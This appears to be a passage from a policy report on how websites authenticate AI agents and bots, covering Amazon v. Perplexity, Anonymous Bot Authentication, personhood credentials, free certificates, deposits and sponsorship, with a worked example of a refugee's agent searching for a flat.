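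They would prefer to extend robots.txt to let each site state which uses it allows, under a standard that no company controls. But robots.txt is only a request, and they concede that many AI scrapers ignore it. A site that wants its rules obeyed must have a way to enforce them, and small sites will probably buy enforcement from a company like Cloudflare. An open standard would make it easier for those sites to change supplier.

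Nemethi accepts that signatures are the right basis for accountable traffic but objects to Cloudflare having so many roles in the system. The company checks the signatures, writes the policy on which bots count as trustworthy, and supplies the figures on how they behave. Cloudflare has since begun to explain its rejections, but a rejected developer still cannot appeal to anyone outside the company.

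### A two-tiered web

Otsuka and colleagues list a "two-tiered web risk" among the main limitations of the OpenID Foundation's approach to agents. On a two-tiered web, recognised agents would get in almost everywhere, while other automated visitors would face login pages, puzzles and refusals.

In the foundation's paper, South traces the danger to agents that operate a browser by clicking buttons and reading pages made for people. These agents bypass the permission checks that services have built for software. A site that can no longer control what programs do with its pages may restrict access to those pages. South concludes that protecting the open web "from lockdown" will require robust authentication of bots and agents.

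South therefore expects authentication to keep the web open, while EFF expects it to close the web. South could be right about signed agents and EFF about unsigned ones. In a hypothetical set of 100 websites, 30 block every bot they don't know and 70 let agents in. Once signatures become common, 25 of the strict sites start to admit signed agents because they can now tell who runs them. But 40 of the 70 open sites start to demand a signature because it has become easy.

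| | Sites open to it before | Sites open to it after |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that signs | 70 | 95 |
| An agent that cannot sign | 70 | 30 |

The agent that signs gains 25 sites and the other loses 40. These numbers are invented, and the real ones depend on what sites would have done without signatures. If heavy bot traffic would have made all 70 open sites put up a login page anyway, signatures preserved access for the agents that have them. If those sites would have stayed open, signatures took access away from the agents that don't. In either case the gap between the two kinds of agent grows, so the difficulty of getting into the upper tier matters a good deal. A woman who runs her own agent is in the lower tier until she publishes a key and finds sites willing to trust it.

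### Amazon v. Perplexity

A signature only shows a site whose agent has arrived. The law determines whether the site may turn away an agent sent by one of its own customers, and Amazon has brought part of that question before the US courts.

Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an optional assistant that can carry out tasks on web pages. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use Amazon's shop. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to give the assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law.

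In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is undecided. It would have barred Perplexity from deploying the assistant on Amazon's site (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*). On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, set the injunction aside.

The ruling depended on how the product worked. When a customer asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which generate instructions and send them back. Her own browser then makes the request to Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took that word to mean a person. They held that the customer was using the assistant as a tool,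 and that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers.

The judges also worried about the customers. Under Amazon's theory, people could face criminal charges for using an assistant in their browser, and courts are supposed to read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They wrote that the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the court left its decision in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

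The decision doesn't give customers a right to send an agent to Amazon. The court limited it to access under the anti-hacking laws and to the facts before it. Ropes & Gray point out that a company might lose if its agent runs on the company's own servers and contacts the shop directly. A footnote in the opinion leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, according to the law professor Eric Goldman, who quotes it in comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The ruling also doesn't prevent Amazon from blocking agents by technical means.

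Amazon has since used both. On 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse, it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. An earlier case suggests that contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. LinkedIn could not use the CFAA to stop the data company hiQ from copying public profiles, but a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

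Customers may still be responsible under contract law, because they agreed to Amazon's terms. Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users if Perplexity itself is not responsible, and sees problems on both sides. If sites can set legal traps in their terms, people may accidentally break the law in everyday life. But Amazon stated its wishes clearly, and sites need some power to keep out hostile visitors, even if they will claim more than they should.

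Amazon compares shopping agents with food delivery apps, which it says should work openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. EFF compares them with browsers, which nobody needs a shop's permission to use. An agent resembles both, because it acts for the customer, as a browser does, but the company that designs it may steer its choices and can profit from the sale. Amazon also complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture customers' passwords. Meta said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details. A signed agent that never handled passwords would meet Amazon's concerns about security and honesty, but the delivery comparison implies that a shop would still be entitled to refuse it.

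### Where refused agents go

A website can easily refuse an agent that gives its name. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Amazon added a rule against ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches live pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. Amazon could bar OpenAI's program with a line in its rules because the program uses a known name. Perplexity withheld its agent's name, and Amazon took the company to court.

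The incentive can be put in simple terms. Let r be the chance that a site refuses an agent that identifies itself, and d the chance that it detects and refuses one that does not. Leaving aside the risk of a lawsuit, an operator gains from honesty only if:

r < d

A site that refuses every identified agent has r = 1, so operators can never gain by being honest there. A site that admits most honest agents and usually catches dishonest ones gives operators a reason to sign. Amazon says Muse did not identify itself, yet Amazon managed to block it, so d is not always low. But Nottingham expects that a bot indistinguishable from a typical browser will usually still get through, and finds that bots are becoming harder to classify.

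Neither case shows an agent that went into hiding after a refusal, since Perplexity withheld its agent's name from the start and Muse was new. The evidence for displacement therefore comes mostly from incentives, with support from the history of people who kept moving to South African cities without a valid pass. How customers would respond is also inferred. Someone whose usual assistant no longer works on a site might install an obscure one that disguises itself, and give it her password. She would have less protection, and the site's operator would know less about its visitors.

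The evidence is better for crawlers that collect data. Reddit restricted the Internet Archive's access to its site because, Reddit said, AI companies had been breaking its rules by taking posts from the archive's copies. People who used the archive to look up old discussions lost that access too.

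## Ways to admit people and agents without standard documents

A website could end most of these exclusions by admitting every agent, but then anyone it banned could immediately return under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* that honest newcomers suffer when people can change names freely, because nobody can tell them apart from cheats who have just done so.

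### Why honest newcomers pay

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet in random pairs each round, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn one point each. If one player cheats a cooperator, the cheat earns two points and the victim loses one. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each round some players leave and others take their places. If everyone has to keep the same name, players can cooperate almost all the time, because they can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. If players can freely take new names, a cheat can come back as a newcomer with a clean record.

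Cooperation can still survive if newcomers "pay their dues". In the model, established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who tolerate it, so nobody wants to become a newcomer again. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better when there are many players who occasionally make mistakes. Early online markets already used similar rules. Sellers on eBay might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and when strangers traded cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to mail theirs first.

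Dues are hardest on people who don't stay long. In the model, dues use up about 5% of the possible gains if players stay for 10 rounds on average, and 14% if they stay for four. Someone who sends an agent to a housing site just to find one flat may be a newcomer the whole time.

A simpler calculation shows how high the barrier has to be. Suppose that cheating gains g, that the site catches a cheat with probability q and cancels the identity, and that a new identity costs c. Cheating doesn't pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

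q × c ≥ g, so c ≥ g / q

If a cheat can gain $200 and the site catches half of all cheats, a new identity must cost at least $400 to deter cheating. Honest newcomers face the same barrier, whether as a fee, a wait or worse treatment. The site can lower the barrier to $250 by catching 80% of cheats. If it also limits what newcomers can do, so that cheating gains only $20, the barrier falls to $25.

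Charging the $400 as a fee causes a further problem, because the same sum matters more to some people than to others. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, poor players value money 100 times as much as rich ones, so a fee large enough to stop the rich from cheating keeps the poor out. A smaller fee may still exclude some poor players while failing to deter the richest.

### Introducers and other papers

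States have had to admit people without standard documents for much longer than websites have. One method is to let an introducer, someone whose identity officials already accept, vouch for an applicant who would otherwise need existing documents to get new ones.

India let people without standard documents enroll in Aadhaar through an introducer, but few did. According to government figures released in 2015 under the right-to-information law, about 219,000 of some 835 million numbers (0.03%) had gone to people who enrolled this way. Nearly everyone else already had other papers. The figures don't show whether few people needed an introducer or few could find one.

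Canada has used vouching more widely. In federal elections, a voter with identification can vouch for a neighbour who has none, and about 120,000 people voted this way in 2011. Each voter could vouch for only one person, so a dishonest voter could add at most one false vote. An official review later found that polling staff had made serious procedural errors in 42% of vouching cases, though these errors were not evidence of fraud. Parliament abolished vouching in 2014 and restored it in 2018.

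Another method is to accept different documents. In 1922 governments began to issue "Nansen passports" to Russians whom the Soviet government had stripped of their citizenship. The passports were named after the League of Nations' commissioner for refugees, and about 450,000 refugees eventually received one. The original version identified the holder but did not guarantee that they could return to the country that had issued it. Accepting more kinds of document helps people who have some evidence of who they are, as India's Supreme Court recognised when it added Aadhaar to the papers that voters could use. It also lets forgers choose whichever document is easiest to fake.

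### Fallbacks and appeals

Neither method helps a widow who has enrolled properly but whose fingerprints the scanner cannot read. She needs a manual fallback, such as a shopkeeper who checks her card by eye and writes down the sale. Officials in Andhra Pradesh had a fallback for people without a smartcard, which may be why that scheme did less harm than Jharkhand's fingerprint readers.

A fallback also lets a dishonest dealer claim that the scanner failed and record a sale that never happened. Inspectors can look for this without turning anyone away by counting manual sales. In a town where 950 people have documents and the scanner wrongly rejects 2% of them, inspectors should expect about 19 manual sales a month, so they would have reason to visit a shop that records 200.

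When an office wrongly refuses applicants, they need to know the reason and have someone else review the case. A second review can find many errors. In the Indian state of Assam, a 2018 draft of the citizens' register left out about four million residents, and some 3.6 million of them filed claims. The final list of 2019 left out 1.9 million, so the process restored about half. But applicants had to show that they or their ancestors had lived in India before late March 1971. A hearing did little for families with no papers that old, because appeals can correct bad decisions under a rule but don't supply the evidence it requires.

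### Asking for more when more is at stake

The simplest remedy for agents is to stop asking for credentials where little can go wrong. The inequality supports the sliding scale that the August 2026 workshop wanted, because g, the gain from cheating, is close to zero when an agent only reads a page. A housing site could let any agent read listings, limit how many landlords a new agent can contact, and ask for credentials only when someone wants to sign a lease. A woman who runs her own agent could then do most of her search without a credential.

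A cheat can get around a value limit by splitting a large fraud into many small ones. If a site asks for papers only when $10 or more is at stake, a thousand agents can take almost $10,000 without showing any. The limit therefore has to apply to whoever is behind the agents, and the site needs some way to tell which agents act for the same person or organization.

Low limits also hurt honest people. Friedman and Resnick found that keeping newcomers to small transactions is less efficient than making them pay dues, because both sides lose the larger deals they could have made. Strict rules at the top can also backfire. Hadfield and colleagues warn that agents that find ordinary payment systems too hard to use may move to less regulated ones, such as cryptocurrency.

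### Anonymous Bot Authentication

Anonymous Bot Authentication (ABA), an IETF draft by Eric Rescorla and Richard Barnes, would let a site limit each agent without learning which agent it is. It builds on another draft, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), which engineers at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare published in July. *MoLE Architecture* describes how one organisation can vouch for a visitor to another without either being able to track the visitor.

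Suppose a woman's agent wants to send messages to landlords through a housing site:

1. The agent registers with an anchor, an organisation that vouches for agents. The anchor sets its own conditions, such as owning a domain name, being a registered company or paying $100. If the agent meets them, the anchor signs an endorsement.
2. On its first visit, the agent contacts the site's moderator, the service that controls access. The moderator accepts endorsements only from anchors it trusts. The agent sends it a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation which shows that the agent has a valid endorsement without revealing the endorsement itself.
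3. The proof includes a number called a nullifier, which the agent's software calculates from the endorsement, the moderator's web address and the current time window. If the agent tries to redeem the same endorsement there again during that window, the same number comes up and the moderator refuses. Other moderators see different numbers, so they cannot match their records.
4. The moderator issues a credential with a quota, say 20 messages.
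5. With each message, the agent proves that it has some quota left. The moderator replaces the credential with one worth one message less, but it can neither see the balance nor connect the message with earlier ones.

The zero-knowledge proof in step 2 takes a lot of computing, so the agent generates the proof once per site and then uses the credential, which takes less computing. All agents with the same anchor must get the same quota, because the moderator can't tell them apart.

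The housing site can now stop an agent from flooding landlords with messages, but it can't use the credential to single out a competitor's agent or a journalist's. According to minutes of the working group's November 2025 meeting (IETF, 2025), Schlesinger said it would be a bad outcome if the group enabled a site to block Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products. Another participant said that commercial operators would be fine and that the group should focus on independent "good actors" with fewer resources. ABA only partly helps such people, because a site may still be able to tell that a visitor is a bot and show it different prices, and it can still recognise a visitor by its internet address.

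The quota works only if endorsements are scarce. Schlesinger and colleagues give the formula for someone who collects several. If each credential allows X requests before the moderator cuts it off, and the person has E endorsements, then:

total requests = X × E

If each endorsement allows 20 messages, a spammer with 50 endorsements can send 1,000. Those messages cost $5,000 if the anchor charges $100 for each endorsement, and nothing if registration is free. If two operators use different sites, each can also double its quota by borrowing the other's endorsement, which the other doesn't need on that site.

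Anonymity also makes it harder to deal with abuse discovered after a visit. A moderator that notices misconduct during a visit can refuse to renew the credential. But if a landlord reports a scam the next day, neither the moderator nor the anchor can tell which credential the sender used. ABA therefore can't support lists of banned agents or audits of what an agent did. The IETF draft accepts this limitation in exchange for anonymity. It also warns that the design has not yet had significant security analysis, and it points out an apparent flaw in the current MoLE protocol. The protocol's nullifier seems to leave out the moderator's identity, which might prevent an agent from using one endorsement at two sites.

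ABA does not help someone whom no anchor will endorse. Rescorla and Barnes would like agents to need only a few credentials, which is easiest with only a few anchors. But a refusal by one anchor matters more when there are fewer of them.

### Personhood credentials

A site can also count people instead of agents. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. An issuer gives each person at most one. The holder uses a different pseudonym at each service, and neither the services nor the issuer can link these pseudonyms, even by working together.

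The method goes back to the "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers that Friedman and Resnick suggested as the alternative to dues. The user's software creates a new key, disguises it by multiplying it by a random number, and sends it to the issuer. The issuer checks that the user has never had an identifier and signs the disguised key. The software then removes the random number, which leaves a valid signature on a key the issuer has never seen. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Because a cheat can't get a second identifier, newcomers who have one no longer need to be penalized for other people's misconduct.

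A person could let an agent use the credential on their behalf. If they made a thousand copies of the agent, all the copies would share one pseudonym at a given site, and therefore one quota. The person would lose the right to send agents there if they ignored the harm those agents did. This addresses the problem of copying, but only for individuals. A bakery chain is not a person, so an employee would have to risk their own credential for the company's agents.

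Enrolment is difficult because an issuer can't limit people to one credential each unless it can recognise someone who already has one. A government can do this with its existing records, and British Columbia already issues something similar, but this doesn't help people without papers. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential, and say that it must remain valid when someone changes citizenship or residence.

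World ID enrols people by scanning their irises instead of checking documents. *BioBind* (2026) describes how a device called the Orb takes the scan and the system checks that the person has not enrolled before. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that the company behind World ID has since launched tools for banks that include checks on AI agents. Applicants don't need papers, but they must get to an Orb, and distance was the most common reason that women without ID gave for not having ID.

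Some people will also refuse to be scanned. In interviews for *Personhood Credentials* (2025), participants generally liked biometrics because they are easy to use, but one would give a fingerprint and not a face scan, fearing that cameras could then track people's movements. Participants also stressed the value of combining several kinds of evidence. Requiring more than one kind is safer but excludes more people. If 90% of people can provide each of two proofs, and the two are independent, only 81% can provide both.

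Limiting each person to one credential also causes problems after it is issued. People can sell their credentials or have them stolen. If the issuer replaces lost credentials readily, some people will collect several, but if it is reluctant, someone whose phone breaks may be locked out of services they need. A mistaken ban from a site also does more harm than it would without the limit, because the person can't start again under another name.

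Adler and colleagues argue that the credential could remain voluntary. Agents with trustworthy principals would have good reason to show one, so people would come to distrust agents without one. But this works only if every honest principal can enrol. If some can't, people will take them for dishonest, and a voluntary credential becomes hard to do without.

### Free certificates

Cost and technical difficulty keep out people who could satisfy an issuer but don't know how to publish a key. The web has solved a similar problem. A website needs a certificate to offer encrypted connections, and owners used to pay for one and install it by hand. In December 2015 the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates to the public. The website's software puts a file specified by Let's Encrypt at a specified address, and the Let's Encrypt server checks that the file is there and issues a certificate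 automatically. Renewal works the same way.

The share of web pages loaded over an encrypted connection rose from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020, according to Let's Encrypt. Free certificates were not the only cause, since browsers had also begun to warn users about unencrypted pages. But because certificates were free, few small sites were shut out when encryption became expected.

A similar service for agents could create a key, confirm that the user controls a web address, publish the key and keep it up to date. The woman with an agent on her own computer would no longer need a programmer. Her agent would also have a lasting name it could use to build a reputation.

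But a free certificate doesn't show whether its owner is honest. By March 2017 Let's Encrypt had issued about 15,000 certificates for web addresses containing "PayPal", and by one researcher's count nearly all of them were for phishing sites. In terms of the inequality, c is close to zero, so free certificates can't deter cheating by themselves. They suit actions where there is little to gain from cheating, or sites that limit newcomers in other ways.

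The IETF draft compares anchors to the authorities that issue web certificates. Those authorities follow a common set of rules, so a website owner can choose among them. If anchors also followed common rules, an agent that one anchor refused could apply to another.

### Refundable deposits

A deposit is fairer than a fee because honest people get it back. If a site needs a new identity to cost $400, it can hold that sum for a year and return it if nothing goes wrong. This costs $20 for someone who could have earned 5% on the money, but it still excludes anyone who doesn't have $400 to start with.

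Somebody also has to decide who loses their deposit. Friedman and Resnick say the advantage of a plain fee is that no central authority has to judge behaviour. Judging agents would be difficult. A site that looked only at what an agent did would keep the bakery's deposit after the attack on copy 700. A deposit scheme therefore needs an appeal, which someone other than the site should hear because the site gains by keeping the deposit.

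### Sponsorship by a trusted organisation

A library, trade union or charity could act as the introducer, in place of a neighbour, and vouch for the agents of people it knows. MoLE would suit this well because the moderator can't see which of its accepted anchors endorsed a visitor. If a housing site accepts both a bank and a refugee charity, it can't single out the charity's clients for worse treatment. But the site can leave the charity off its list, and if the list contains only one anchor, the site knows who endorsed each visitor.

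A sponsor could also keep the principal's name on file, like the neutral party in the workshop's proposal. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares such an arrangement to the way internet providers can identify a customer for a criminal investigation. This record would make the principal easier to trace than under ABA.

Sponsors can be careless or corrupt. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. A 2009 study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. An agent sponsor with low standards would attract operators whom nobody else would endorse. Sites could stop accepting that sponsor's endorsements, but this would also shut out its honest clients. Limiting the number of endorsements a new sponsor can give would reduce the damage, as Canada does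 by letting each voter vouch for only one other person.

### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | Exclusion it cures | Abuse risk | Dependence on a gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introducers | No documents | Introducers may lie or sell their help | High: someone recognised must agree to vouch |
| Alternative documents | Lack of one particular document | Forgers choose the weakest | Medium: the issuer decides what counts |
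| Manual fallback | Failed checks | Staff may invent failures | Medium: depends on staff at the counter |
| Reasons and appeal | Wrong decisions | Low, if urgent suspensions stay in force | Lower, if an outside body decides |
| Requirements that rise with the stakes | Needless checks on harmless uses | Many small frauds | Low for small actions, high for large ones |
| Anonymous Bot Authentication | Tracking and blocking of individual agents | Several endorsements per operator, and no bans afterwards | High: needs an anchor that the site accepts |
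| Personhood credentials | Distrust of newcomers and people who want privacy | Sale and theft | High: the issuer controls enrolment |
| Free automated certificates | Cost and technical difficulty | High, since cheats get them too | Low, if there are several issuers |
| Refundable deposits | Lack of a reputation | Rich cheats can afford to lose them | Medium: someone decides on forfeits |
| Sponsorship | Lack of papers or reputation | Careless sponsors | High: needs a sponsor that the site accepts |

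### A refugee looking for a flat

Suppose a woman fled her country without papers. Her new country has recognised her as a refugee, but her identity card has not arrived. She runs an agent with an open-weight model on a second-hand laptop, because her messages mention why she fled and she doesn't want a company to store them. She asks the agent to find her a flat.

Reading the listings should not require a credential. If the site requires a signature even for that, a free certificate would be enough, but she has no domain name, so she would need a web address from someone else.

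Sending messages to landlords is harder, because spammers want to do it too. A refugee who doesn't have government papers yet can't use a personhood credential that relies on them. An iris scan would work if there were an Orb nearby, but someone who has fled a government may not want to hand over biometric data. She can't afford a $400 deposit unless somebody lends it to her. A refugee charity that has met her could endorse her agent through ABA without seeing a passport. The site wouldn't learn that she was the charity's client, and the charity wouldn't learn which flats she had asked about. If a fraudster tricked the charity into giving out five endorsements, each with a quota of 20 messages, the site would get at most 100 unwanted messages, which it could tolerate.

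She can no longer stay anonymous when she applies for a particular flat, because the landlord needs to know who will live there and pay the rent. A credential for her agent can't establish that, so she needs an alternative document, such as the letter that granted her refugee status, or a caseworker who can vouch for her. The 1951 Refugee Convention requires states to issue identity papers to refugees who have no valid travel document. In England, landlords must check that a tenant has the right to rent, and they can ask the Home Office to confirm it when the Home Office still has the tenant's documents.

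She also needs a way to recover from failures. If her laptop breaks, the charity can endorse a new agent, though some people may falsely claim to have lost a laptop to get a second quota. If the site suspends her agent by mistake, she needs a phone number that a person answers quickly, because the flat may be gone by the time an appeal succeeds.

She therefore needs sponsorship more than any other remedy, but has the least control over it. There may be no charity in her town, or the housing site may accept only commercial anchors. MoLE lets each moderator choose its anchors, so only a law could make the site's owner accept a charity.
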